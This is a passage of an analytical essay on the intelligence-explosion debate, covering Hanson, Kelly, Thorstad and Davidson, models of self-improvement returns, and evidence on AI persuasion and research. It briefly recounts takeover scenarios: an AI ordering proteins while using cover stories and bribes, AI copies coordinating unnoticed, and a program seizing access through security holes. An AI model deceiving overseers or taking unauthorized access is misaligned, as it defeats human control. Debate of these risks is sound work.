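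Some of the more useful criticism came from people close to the Institute's own circle. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that MIRI's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, needed a sudden jump in AI's abilities to reach its conclusion but did little to defend the old argument for an intelligence explosion. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the book's case did not depend on one. If he is right, MIRI's best-known public argument no longer depended by 2025 on the idea that had made the Institute well known.

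In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, published a paper on an intelligence explosion with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. In 2009 the AAAI panel had wanted to tell the public how unlikely such an event was. Interest from experts of this rank would have mattered a great deal to XiXiDu and Karnofsky, who had looked for it and found hardly any. These researchers' interest makes it unreasonable to dismiss the subject as a sect's obsession, but it does less to vindicate the Institute, which had expected a hand-written program rather than a neural network to start the explosion.

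## Is intelligence one quantity, and does it bring power?

The Institute assumed that intelligence is a single general ability that engineers can increase in a machine, and that enough of it brings power over everybody else. The interest of famous researchers did not settle whether these assumptions were right. Hanson doubted them but still expected very capable AI. He suspected that the Institute's argument got much of its appeal from the vagueness of the word "intelligence".

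### The betterness explosion

Hanson's 2011 blog post "The Betterness Explosion" is about a man who discovers the beginnings of a grand theory of betterness. He uses it to make himself healthier, richer, sexier and better organised, and to make the theory better. After a few rounds he can build better companies, win elections or raise a better army, and soon he owns or rules the world. It therefore seems very important that the first person to discover the theory be nice.

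Nobody worries about this, because there is no reason to think that such a theory exists. "Better" mostly expresses what people want, and the things that make bread better have little to do with the things that make a tax law better. Hanson argued that people who feared an intelligence explosion used "intelligence" in almost the same way, to mean mental betterness. An intelligent person, company or machine has many useful abilities. Making it more intelligent requires improving many of them, and Hanson knew of no quick way to do that except by removing a handicap. A drugged man who sobers up gets better at nearly everything, but he only returns to his earlier level. So if "intelligent" just means good at everything, saying that an intelligent machine could make itself more intelligent doesn't explain how it would do so.

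One of Hanson's readers objected that the comparison was unfair, because no mechanism could produce both a better cup of tea and a better girlfriend, but there may well be mechanisms that support many kinds of intelligent behaviour, and engineers may be able to improve those. The objection is good where someone can name the mechanism, and the Institute could name a few, such as speed and memory, which help a computer with nearly everything it does. The parody is a stronger argument against the idea that an AI would discover some deep principle of thought and become better at everything within days.

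Hanson had made much the same point about cities in a February 2010 post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. By the estimates he used, the land under most of New York City and nearby parts of New Jersey was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002 and $28 trillion in 2006. (He put the area's real estate at over 30 per cent of the total for all developed countries in 2002, though his own figures give about 27.) People pay this much to be near the other people there, and nobody fully understands how the city produces that value. Hanson imagined some very clever people finding a deep mathematical theory of cities and designing a city so good that everyone moves there. They would spend the trillions they earned on better theories and cities, and finally on a war machine that enslaves the rest of humanity. Hanson did not believe in this "city-ularity", because "What makes cities work well is mostly getting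 lots of details right." He thought the same of minds, whose parts depend on each other as intricately as a city's citizens do.

Yet cities do follow some simple laws. In the podcast episode Mindscape's *Luis Bettencourt on the Universal Properties of Self Organizing Cities* (2026), the physicist Luis Bettencourt discusses why people in large cities produce more patents each, walk faster and need less infrastructure per person. In his earlier work with colleagues, many of a city's social outputs grew roughly as its population to the power 1.15, so a city twice as big produces about 11 per cent more of them per person (2^0.15 ≈ 1.11). This law can be used to predict what tends to happen when a city grows, but not to decide which of the city's many details to change. A measure of general intelligence could likewise be real but of little help to someone trying to build a mind.

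### A general ability without a general theory

Psychologists measured general ability long before anyone could explain it. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, compares intelligence with strength. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72. Left-hand and right-hand grip strength correlate at 0.76, and everyone still treats strength as a meaningful word even though one arm can be stronger than the other. Verbal and mathematical ability also go together across species and language models, since humans do better than chimpanzees, cows and fish on both parts of the test, as GPT-4 does compared with GPT-3.

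A correlation of 0.72 means that one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52), so many people could still be good at only one of them. It also doesn't prove that there is a single mental ability that could be increased. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that scores will correlate without one if every test draws on a large sample of many small, independent abilities, because the samples will overlap. This explanation would fit Hanson's view well, because it makes general intelligence a real measurement of a great many details.

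For an engineer, though, what intelligence is matters less than whether one change can improve many abilities together. This has happened with language models. When companies trained bigger networks on more text with more computing power, the models got better at law exams, programming and translation, although nobody had worked out a separate improvement for each. In what he called the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which can use more computing power eventually beat the details that researchers put in by hand. This counts strongly against Hanson's view as a forecast of how AI would improve. But it does little to confirm the picture he was mocking, since the improvement took more machines, more text and months of training, and nobody found the deep theory.

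Another dispute was whether intelligence explains anything after the fact. In the comments on *The Futility of Intelligence*, a LessWrong reader held that saying General Lee won a battle because he was intelligent is as reasonable as saying cavalry has an advantage over artillery because it is fast. A sceptic knew what to expect from a victory by superior numbers or better rifles, but could think of no way to measure tactical ability except to make generals fight each other repeatedly and see who wins. Chess ratings work like that and predict the next game quite well, but they predict only chess. There are no earlier contests from which to forecast whether an AI could conquer the world.

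Other arguments went wrong because the meaning of "intelligence" changed partway through. On Econlib (2013), the economist Bryan Caplan made much the same point as More, that even people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to get any more intelligent. He asked, "If they can't do it, who can?" Some readers answered that people do make themselves more intelligent, with pencil and paper, computers and well-run organisations. Others agreed that people can't, but gave the usual reply that a machine would have access to its own code. A pencil makes someone more intelligent only if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals. In that sense, humanity became far more intelligent between 1700 and 2000 with practically the same brains.

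Hanson (2012) thought that only this wider ability mattered. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he took a passage from Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper and replaced "machines" and "AI" with "descendants". The altered passage warns that humanity's descendants may surpass it in science, manufacturing, charm and strategy, and may unintentionally destroy what it values. Hanson saw this as an old problem. Human capacity has grown over history, its growth has sped up in a few big steps, and values have changed faster whenever capacity grew faster, so people live to see more powerful successors with stranger values. He thought it made little difference whether the successors are machines or biological beings, or whether their power comes from intelligence or brute strength. He called those who would hold back the growth of capacity until they could fix their successors' values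 "value totalitarians", though he admitted that their approach deserved consideration.

The LessWrong member who reposted the comment replied that calling a computer virus or a nuclear weapon design humanity's "child" is no reason to treat it like one. Another reader pointed out that human generations have seldom had both the power and the wish to exterminate their parents. These replies are about values, but Hanson's comment also bears on intelligence, and there it helps the Institute more than he may have intended. If only capacity matters, the Institute doesn't have to prove that intelligence is one quantity, because a machine that outdoes people at manufacturing, strategy and charm is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent. The Institute still has to explain how a machine that thinks well would come to have all that capacity.

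### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, denies that thinking well is enough to bring power. In *Thinkism* (2008), he accepts that people can probably build a machine more intelligent than themselves, and supposes that one appears on the web on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He expects "not much" to happen the next day. The essay quotes a very different forecast by the Institute, in which an AI absorbs the Internet's spare computing power within hours, solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins a few hours later, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by FedEx and, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

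Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking well enough about a problem will solve it. He argued that no intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because the literature does not contain enough of the right data. Someone has to do the experiments, which can go no faster than the cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but researchers must still check the results against real cells, which are slow. Max More had also told the Extropians that a superintelligence would have to wait for its experiments. Kelly's point about missing data is stronger, because it applies even to a machine that can wait but has no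 laboratory.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the FedEx scenario in December 2008. Hanson said it might take "more than a few mail-order proteins" to take over the world. Yudkowsky asked why, given that ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, are fairly general molecular factories and can copy themselves. Hanson answered that he was only pointing out how much intelligence Yudkowsky had assumed. A week-old box that had done nothing visible except order some proteins would have to know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky also expected the AI to invent cover stories and pay bribes to hide what it was doing. The plan depends on how much of the necessary knowledge was already available in 2008, which neither of them could say.

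*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, argues that people often have the pieces of a discovery for centuries before anyone puts them together. The Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but nobody is known to have flown one before 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. The Greeks built a bronze machine with about thirty gears to show the positions of the planets, and nobody built anything as complex for more than a thousand years afterward. These examples support the claim that a better thinker could get more out of existing knowledge. They don't show that thought alone was missing, because a Roman balloonist would also have needed a lot of expensive cloth and a reason to fly.

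The reply also argues that good thinkers need less data. In one study, half of the people tested recognised a portrait of Napoleon that was six pixels by seven, which takes about 168 bits to describe. But they had seen Napoleon before, so the 168 bits only had to pick out his face from those they already knew. The example therefore shows how much people can do with little new data when they already have a lot.

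Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments a researcher needs, but only to a limit. Suppose there are 1,024 equally plausible explanations for something, and each experiment has two possible results. A researcher who tests the explanations one at a time will need about 512 experiments on average. The best possible experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, so a perfect researcher needs ten, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. No amount of intelligence gets the average below ten unless the researcher has reason to consider some explanations more likely from the start. If each experiment takes two months, the perfect researcher finishes in 20 months instead of about 85 years. It may even be possible to design all ten experiments in advance, run them at the same time and get the answer in two months.

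Real experiments are noisy and seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, but the calculation suggests that both sides have a point. Better thinking can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, as *Think Twice* claims with its example of a superintelligence that learns from ten experiments what a lesser mind would learn from a thousand. Some experiments are still necessary, though, and those take as long as Kelly said. *Think Twice* lists other ways to speed things up, including robots that test many chemicals at once. It also cites the Second World War, when radar, jet aircraft, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers appeared within six years. But work on several of these had begun before the war, and *Think Twice* attributes the speed to more money, more scientists and harder work, so the example is weak evidence of what greater intelligence would do.

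The protein folding problem has since provided a fairly good test. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins about as well as laboratory methods can measure them. It could do this because biologists had spent about fifty years determining some 170,000 protein structures by experiment and putting them in a public database. The Institute was right that a machine could find a solution that people had missed in data they already had, though nobody has yet produced the self-assembling factory. Kelly was also right that somebody had to collect the data first.

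### Brains, culture and numbers

In comparing humans with chimpanzees, the Institute attributes human dominance to the brain, but the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes most of it to culture. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people are not especially good at solving new problems alone but are very good at copying each other, so skills build up over generations until everyone depends on knowledge that nobody could have worked out in a lifetime.

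Henrich's evidence includes European explorers who died in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha people there ate cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began making their own flour from it. They ate it daily but grew weaker and died, probably because they skipped preparation steps that make the plant safe. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha. Burke and Wills had human intelligence and a strong incentive to use it, but they lacked the experience with nardoo that other people had accumulated over a few thousand years.

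Experiments with young children support the same conclusion. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at judging space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. Adult humans, however, would easily beat chimpanzees at all of these tests, and it is hard to say how much of their advantage comes from a mature brain and how much from what other people have taught them.

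Population size matters too, because a larger group has more people who may discover something and more people to copy. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific island societies with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, when Europeans first described them, though the study covered only ten societies. Bettencourt's patent data fit the same pattern, but city size doesn't explain all of it, because inventive people also move to big cities.

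Yudkowsky answered the cultural account in his debate with Hanson. He divided the causes of human achievement into levels: evolution built the brain, the brain's hidden algorithms do the thinking, and people use them to accumulate knowledge and ways of finding more, such as science. He agreed that brains had stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand years while knowledge grew. But he thought that people give knowledge too much credit because it is the only part they can see varying. Comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose brains do differ, shows that culture needs a brain that can take it in. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but no one can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

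Henrich would agree with that last sentence. The disagreement is about what a better brain would add once culture exists. Perhaps once a brain is good enough to learn from others, most further gains come from accumulated knowledge and larger populations. Or perhaps each further improvement to the brain would help about as much as the last. The chimpanzee comparison fits both possibilities, since chimpanzees fall below the threshold if there is one. Yudkowsky wrote that the comparison only "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a critical threshold, because humans and chimpanzees diverged long enough ago to have developed many separate adaptations.

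The cultural account, which holds that humans owe their power to shared knowledge and numbers, is less comforting than it first seems, because machines can have both. One brilliant machine without them would be about as helpless as Burke and Wills, but a language model learns from a large part of everything people have written, which is most of what anybody has found a way to pass on in words. The Cyc project had tried since the 1980s to give a computer common sense by typing facts into it. In 2008 Hanson admired the size of its knowledge base, and Yudkowsky said that without better algorithms it was no more frightening than a dictionary. Language models have both the knowledge and the algorithms, and once a company has trained one, it can run millions of copies. They mainly lack what people learn by doing and never write down.

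### Capability and power

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. They think humans owe most of this power to technology and little to recent changes in the brain, and that people can use AI to increase it further. A more capable AI does not automatically have more power, because people decide what it may control. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before they hand over important jobs.

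This separation is useful because it gives people working on safety something to control besides an AI's goals. A company can refuse to let a very capable model spend money or run commands. The separation is less reassuring as a prediction that power will be withheld, because companies were quick to sell agents, and a sufficiently capable program may find a security hole and take access that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is therefore sound only as long as people both want to withhold power and know how to.

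Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 by asking who has power now. His objection that Stalin would count as the most intelligent person ever grew out of a conversation about Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel considered all three competent and clever, but people have something else in mind when they imagine a superintelligence. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and he suspected that extreme power might correlate more closely with height. Games like Go and Diplomacy reward strategic reasoning, but political power comes mostly from authority that many people accept as legitimate.

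Patel did not deny that an AI could seek power or have a politician's skills. He argued that companies mostly train AI for valuable tasks such as coding, which does not make it much better at gaining authority. He also distinguished individuals from societies. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel cited the economist Garett Jones, who found that a country's average IQ predicts its success much better than a person's IQ predicts his income. National IQ data are often poor, and rich countries also feed and educate children better, so a country's success may partly cause its higher IQ. The Trevithick example is better support for Patel's expectation that firms run by AIs will outcompete everyone else in the ordinary way, rather than one AI outthinking them all.

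A reader of Patel's essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable AI could work towards the same goals. Human groups need both people who understand physics and people who can manage others, and the managers usually end up in charge. One AI could have both abilities. The reader added that a leader with great authority may not know what science would let him do with it. The reply is good, but it assumes that the copies want the same thing and can coordinate without anyone noticing. Patel's own distinction between individuals and societies supports the reply, because a large population of AIs resembles Britain more than it resembles Trevithick.

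A related weakness is that Patel compares people with other people, and the Institute had always thought such comparisons could reveal little. Evidence against him would have to come from machines whose abilities lie outside the human range, and some evidence of that kind existed by 2026.

### Mathematics, laboratories, software and persuasion

AI has improved fastest at mathematics. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent fourteen months later on a corrected version of that tier, which had 43 problems instead of 50. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check,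 and OpenAI warned that the others might contain mistakes.

Kelly's objection is weakest in mathematics, because mathematicians don't need to run experiments with colliders or cells. The results show that thought can improve very quickly where the work requires little else, but they don't establish that the same speed is possible in medicine or that a brilliant mathematician, human or artificial, would have much power over anyone.

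Laboratory work depends much more on manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices were given a series of tasks modelled on producing a virus. One group could use language models and the Internet, and the other only the Internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the first group (about four people) and 6.6 per cent of the second (about five) completed the core tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that fell just short of significance.

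So those models did not turn beginners into competent virologists, and written advice seems a poor substitute for practice. But so few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also does not show that great ability in mathematics fails to carry over to the laboratory, because its models came from the period when the best AI solved about one in twenty of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Nobody has published a similar trial with the models of 2026.

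Software should be an easier case than biology, because programmers can test a program without waiting for cells to grow. Yet the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and releases of software by only about 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30 per cent rise in releases is what one would expect if coding had been about 36 per cent of the work:

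1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3.

On the same assumptions, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about 56 per cent, because somebody would still have to decide what to build, check it and deal with the users. This is a rough model that treats activity as speed, and it describes people using AI for only part of a job. An AI that also took over the other 64 per cent of the work would not face the same limit, although it could not give users more hours to try new programs. The finding supports More and Kelly's view that a gain in one skill is slow to reach the rest of the economy, but it is little evidence about a machine that has all the skills.

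The evidence on persuasion should worry Patel most, because he thought of power as something that other people grant. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports experiments in which AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations show that the AI affected more than answers on a questionnaire.

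Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments don't quite refute them, since a person who gives to charity may be glad they did. They do show that AI's advantage over people extends to a social skill, as Yudkowsky expected when he counted charisma among the things that brains produce. But winning a donation in one conversation is far from having lasting authority. None of the experiments tested whether an AI could keep supporters for years while rivals told them not to listen, as a politician must. However, an AI can talk to many households at once, which a canvasser can't do.

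## Does self-improvement speed up or slow down?

The Institute expected AI to gain abilities quickly because each improvement would help produce the next. Critics from Hanson onwards answered that improvements would get harder to find. Both can be true, and the pace then depends on whether the AI's design ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### A better designer with a harder job

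In 2011 a LessWrong reader called antigonus pointed out in a comment on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* that people kept mixing up two claims. Antigonus wrote f(*x*, *y*) for the difficulty, perhaps in expected time, that a designer with an IQ of *x* has in building a mind with an IQ of *y*. The first claim is that f(*x*, *y*) falls as *x* rises, which is easy to believe because a cleverer designer should find any fixed target easier. The second, which an intelligence explosion requires, is that f(*x*, *x* + 1) falls as *x* rises, so that each designer finds it easier to surpass *itself* than the last designer did.

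If people build an AI with an IQ of 180, it will probably be much better than they are at building one with an IQ of 190. But it won't necessarily take less time than they did, because they only had to reach 180. Antigonus complained that writers confused the two claims "shockingly often" and gave an article by Bostrom as an example.

Chalmers had supported the second claim by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. Antigonus replied that a basic computer is far less intelligent than an average human, so the example doesn't show a designer surpassing himself. Thorstad later objected that the example comes from the earliest days of computing, when easy ideas were still available. He also argued that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more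 intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer, so intelligence may not have made the difference.

Other readers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion. One, torekp, argued that evolution had produced human intelligence quite recently and would probably have gone further if culture had not overtaken it. A computer that imitated evolution might therefore surpass human intelligence, and faster hardware would speed up the process. Antigonus agreed that more selection would have made people cleverer on average, but thought the human brain might be close to the best its basic design allows. In that case, raising the average IQ by 50 points might still not produce anyone with an IQ of 200.

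Another reader, jacob_cannell, thought engineers could produce the explosion without a cleverer design, by running minds of ordinary human ability a million times faster and making trillions of them. This avoids the problem of surpassing oneself, but leaves open how much all those minds would improve the software.

### How long each doubling takes

A simple model makes the question exact. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. Suppose also that each doubling takes *h* times as much research as the one before. Then each doubling takes *h* ÷ 2 times as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the rest go like this:

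| *h* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 years | 0.25 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | no limit |
| 3 | 2 years | 3 years | 4.5 years | 6.75 years | no limit |

If *h* is 1, the work never gets harder, as Yudkowsky assumed in his 1996 doubling argument. If *h* is 2, the harder work exactly cancels the faster thinking, and progress is exponential at a steady rate. If *h* is 3, progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting better and never has to wait for a person.

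Ideas get harder to find whenever *h* is above 1, but progress still speeds up as long as *h* is below 2, so critics need to show more than that ideas are getting harder to find. AI speeds up research in every row of the table, so believers can't make their case by showing only that it does.

Economists usually measure the same thing the other way round. They add up all the research effort that has ever gone into some kind of software and ask how many times the software doubles in quality when that total doubles. They call the answer *r*, and it is related to *h* by

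*h* = 2^(1/*r*).

If *r* is 2, for example, one doubling of total effort produces two doublings of quality, so each doubling of quality requires total effort to grow by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. This factor, *h*, is 2 when *r* is 1 and 3 when *r* is 0.63. Progress speeds up only if *r* is above 1.

"Twice as good" here means that the software does the same work with half the computing power. Research speed would plausibly double too, because a company could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But the model also assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, that they always have enough computing power for experiments, and that *r* stays the same as the software improves. The last assumption must fail eventually, because nothing real can double infinitely many times in four years. Still, ten quick doublings would make software about a thousand times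 as efficient, which would be alarming even if progress then stopped.

### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for the general question of how much further improvement results when a given gain in intelligence is used to improve intelligence. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it. His own case in the paper was informal, and he presented the whole subject as an open problem.

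He returned to the nuclear chain reaction to explain why extending a trend without knowing its cause can be dangerous. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of short-lived fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood this and pulled the control rod out a little at a time. Someone who relied only on the graph and kept adding uranium might have killed many students.

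In Yudkowsky's comparison, the late neutrons correspond roughly to improvements that need a new chip factory, and the prompt ones to improvements that an AI can make by rewriting its software or taking over more computers. He described three possibilities for an AI, with *k* well below one, just above one and far above one. He did not offer the pile as evidence that an AI would behave the same way.

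He called the first an intelligence fizzle. For many problems in computer science, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying computing power by a constant factor. An AI that puts in 1,024 units of work might get back the base-2 logarithm, or 10 units. If it reinvests those, it puts in 1,034 units and gets back 10.01. Further rounds add practically nothing. In this scenario, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one, and it might be cheaper to keep employing people.

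The second possibility, intelligence combustion, is close to Hanson's view, though Yudkowsky noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. The world economy is already full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AIs would gradually do more of its work, and growth would speed up until the economy took between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky expected the third possibility, the intelligence explosion.

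His evidence came partly from the human past. Evolution took something like two million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about the same time, rather than ten times as long, to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. The later gains therefore don't seem to have been enormously harder to reach than the earlier ones. He also argued that history since then understates what reinvestment can do. People who invented farming, science and computers could not use what they gained to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

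The comparison is useful because natural selection did not become a better designer as its products improved. It shows how the difficulty of each improvement changes while the designer's ability stays the same, which is what *h* measures. If each step up took about the same amount of selection, *h* was close to 1, and a designer that improved along with its product would have sped up.

But equal time need not mean equal effort, since the number of our ancestors and the strength of selection both changed. We also don't know that the two steps were equal in size. If culture explains much of what *Homo sapiens* achieved, the second step in the brain may have been smaller than its results suggest. A step that was easy for evolution might also be hard for an engineer. And only a species that evolved intelligence fairly easily is around to ask the question, so our own history would look easy even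 if such histories are rare. Yudkowsky called his one-sentence version "incredibly oversimplified" and discussed several of these difficulties at length. The evidence makes a very high *h* less likely, but does little to settle whether *h* is above or below 2.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

David Thorstad, in a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, thinks the Institute and its successors need extraordinary evidence because the growth they expected is so extraordinary. Most of them expected something faster than ordinary exponential growth. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown more than a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18.

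Thorstad also warns that such growth has to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model that closely fitted the acceleration predicted an infinite population in 2026. The actual population is about 8 billion. The model failed because it left out changes in how many children people wanted, and a model of self-improving AI could easily leave out something important too.

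His main argument is the one Hanson made in 1998, that researchers find the easy ideas first. He compares them to people fishing in a deep pond, who are soon left with only the shrewd fish at the bottom. In the 1950s drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation, and in the 2000s they got less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. By 2014, sustaining Moore's Law took eighteen times as much research as it had in 1971. He argues that using AIs as researchers would not help, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain, whoever is looking for them.

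These figures show that *h* is above 1, but not that it is above 2. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. An eighteenfold rise in the research needed over 21 doublings is a rise of about 14 per cent per doubling, so *h* is only 1.14. If the same chips had also done the research, at a rate proportional to their transistor counts, Moore's Law would have accelerated sharply even though each doubling took more research than the last.

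Thorstad therefore also denies that research would rise in proportion to the hardware. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil, exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance.

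This is a good reason not to equate chips with intelligence, but whether progress is linear depends on the scale. On the rating scale used in chess and Go, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds. The argument depends on how much useful research a better machine would do, which neither a rating nor an IQ measures. Believers had not measured it either, and Thorstad is right that they were the ones making the bold prediction.

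Thorstad's strongest objections are to Bostrom's version of the argument, in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom says that intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power", the design effort applied, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. To get growth that becomes infinite in 18 months, he assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this by supposing that AI systems had been doubling in ability about every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's Law and advances in software. But chip researchers had needed far more effort over time, so the history Bostrom relies on is evidence against his assumption. His other reasons include larger databases, faster hardware and the possibility that a single clever insight is all that's missing. Thorstad replies that the first two are plausible but need not lead to an explosion,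 and that the third only restates the hope that one will happen.

### A reply to Thorstad

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and an academic who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as cdkg wrote a philosophical and empirical reply. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, cdkg introduces their paper, which separates a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This seems right, at least if the weak hypothesis allows growth to die out after a while. Thorstad's objections apply mostly to sustained growth over many orders of magnitude, and a burst that packed ten years of progress into one and then stopped would still leave very little time to react.

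Davidson and cdkg also assume that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. A commenter objected that giving ChatGPT twice as long to think does not make its answers twice as good. Cdkg replied that copies would work on different tasks, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. A laboratory with a brilliant engineer called Ava could copy her or hire more people, but the new hires would on average be less talented than her copies. The commenter granted that a few copies of Ava would be very useful but thought that a whole company of them would be "a literal groupthink factory" because they would all have the same blind spots.

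Muehlhauser's readers had raised the same worry about a billion Einsteins. Companies can reduce the problem by training several different models, but that would hardly remove it. In the model of doublings, if twice as many researchers make progress only 1.5 times as fast, *h* has to be below 1.5 rather than below 2 for progress to speed up, which requires an *r* above 1.7 instead of 1.

### Attempts to measure the returns

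Several groups have tried to measure *r* for real software. They compare how much the computing power a program needs for the same job falls each year with how much research went into improving the program. Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated *r* for several kinds of software in 2024. Their estimates were mostly above 1, though the one for the chess program Stockfish was a little below.

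Comments on the draft of *Rebooting the Singularity* showed how easily these numbers can change. The draft gave an *r* of 1.51 for linear programming, a standard method for planning and scheduling. One commenter checked the source and read the central estimate as 1.077. The draft also gave 0.082 as the bottom of a confidence interval that should have run from 0.82 to 2.42. Cdkg accepted that correction and explained that the 1.51 was meant to come from a simpler estimate in the same table, which seemed less likely to depend on the choice of model. With an *r* of 1.51, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the one before, and with 1.077 it takes 95 per cent as long. The corrected interval includes both slowing down and speeding up.

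In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought put *r* for AI software somewhere between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. To see how much that range covers, suppose AI software first doubles in efficiency in about 7.6 months, which is the pace if efficiency triples every year:

| *r* | *h* | Second doubling | Third doubling | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 21 months | 5 years | no limit |
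| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6.7 months | 6 months | about 6 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.6 months | 2.8 months | about 19 months |

At the low end, self-improvement would end almost immediately. At the median, it would speed up, but slowly enough that a government might notice. Davidson and Houlden used a fuller model, which included limits on how far software can improve and an initial boost from automating the research. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. These forecasts are much less extreme than Yudkowsky's 1998 forecast of one hour to one year, though three years of progress in one would still be a large acceleration.

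### Computing power and experiments

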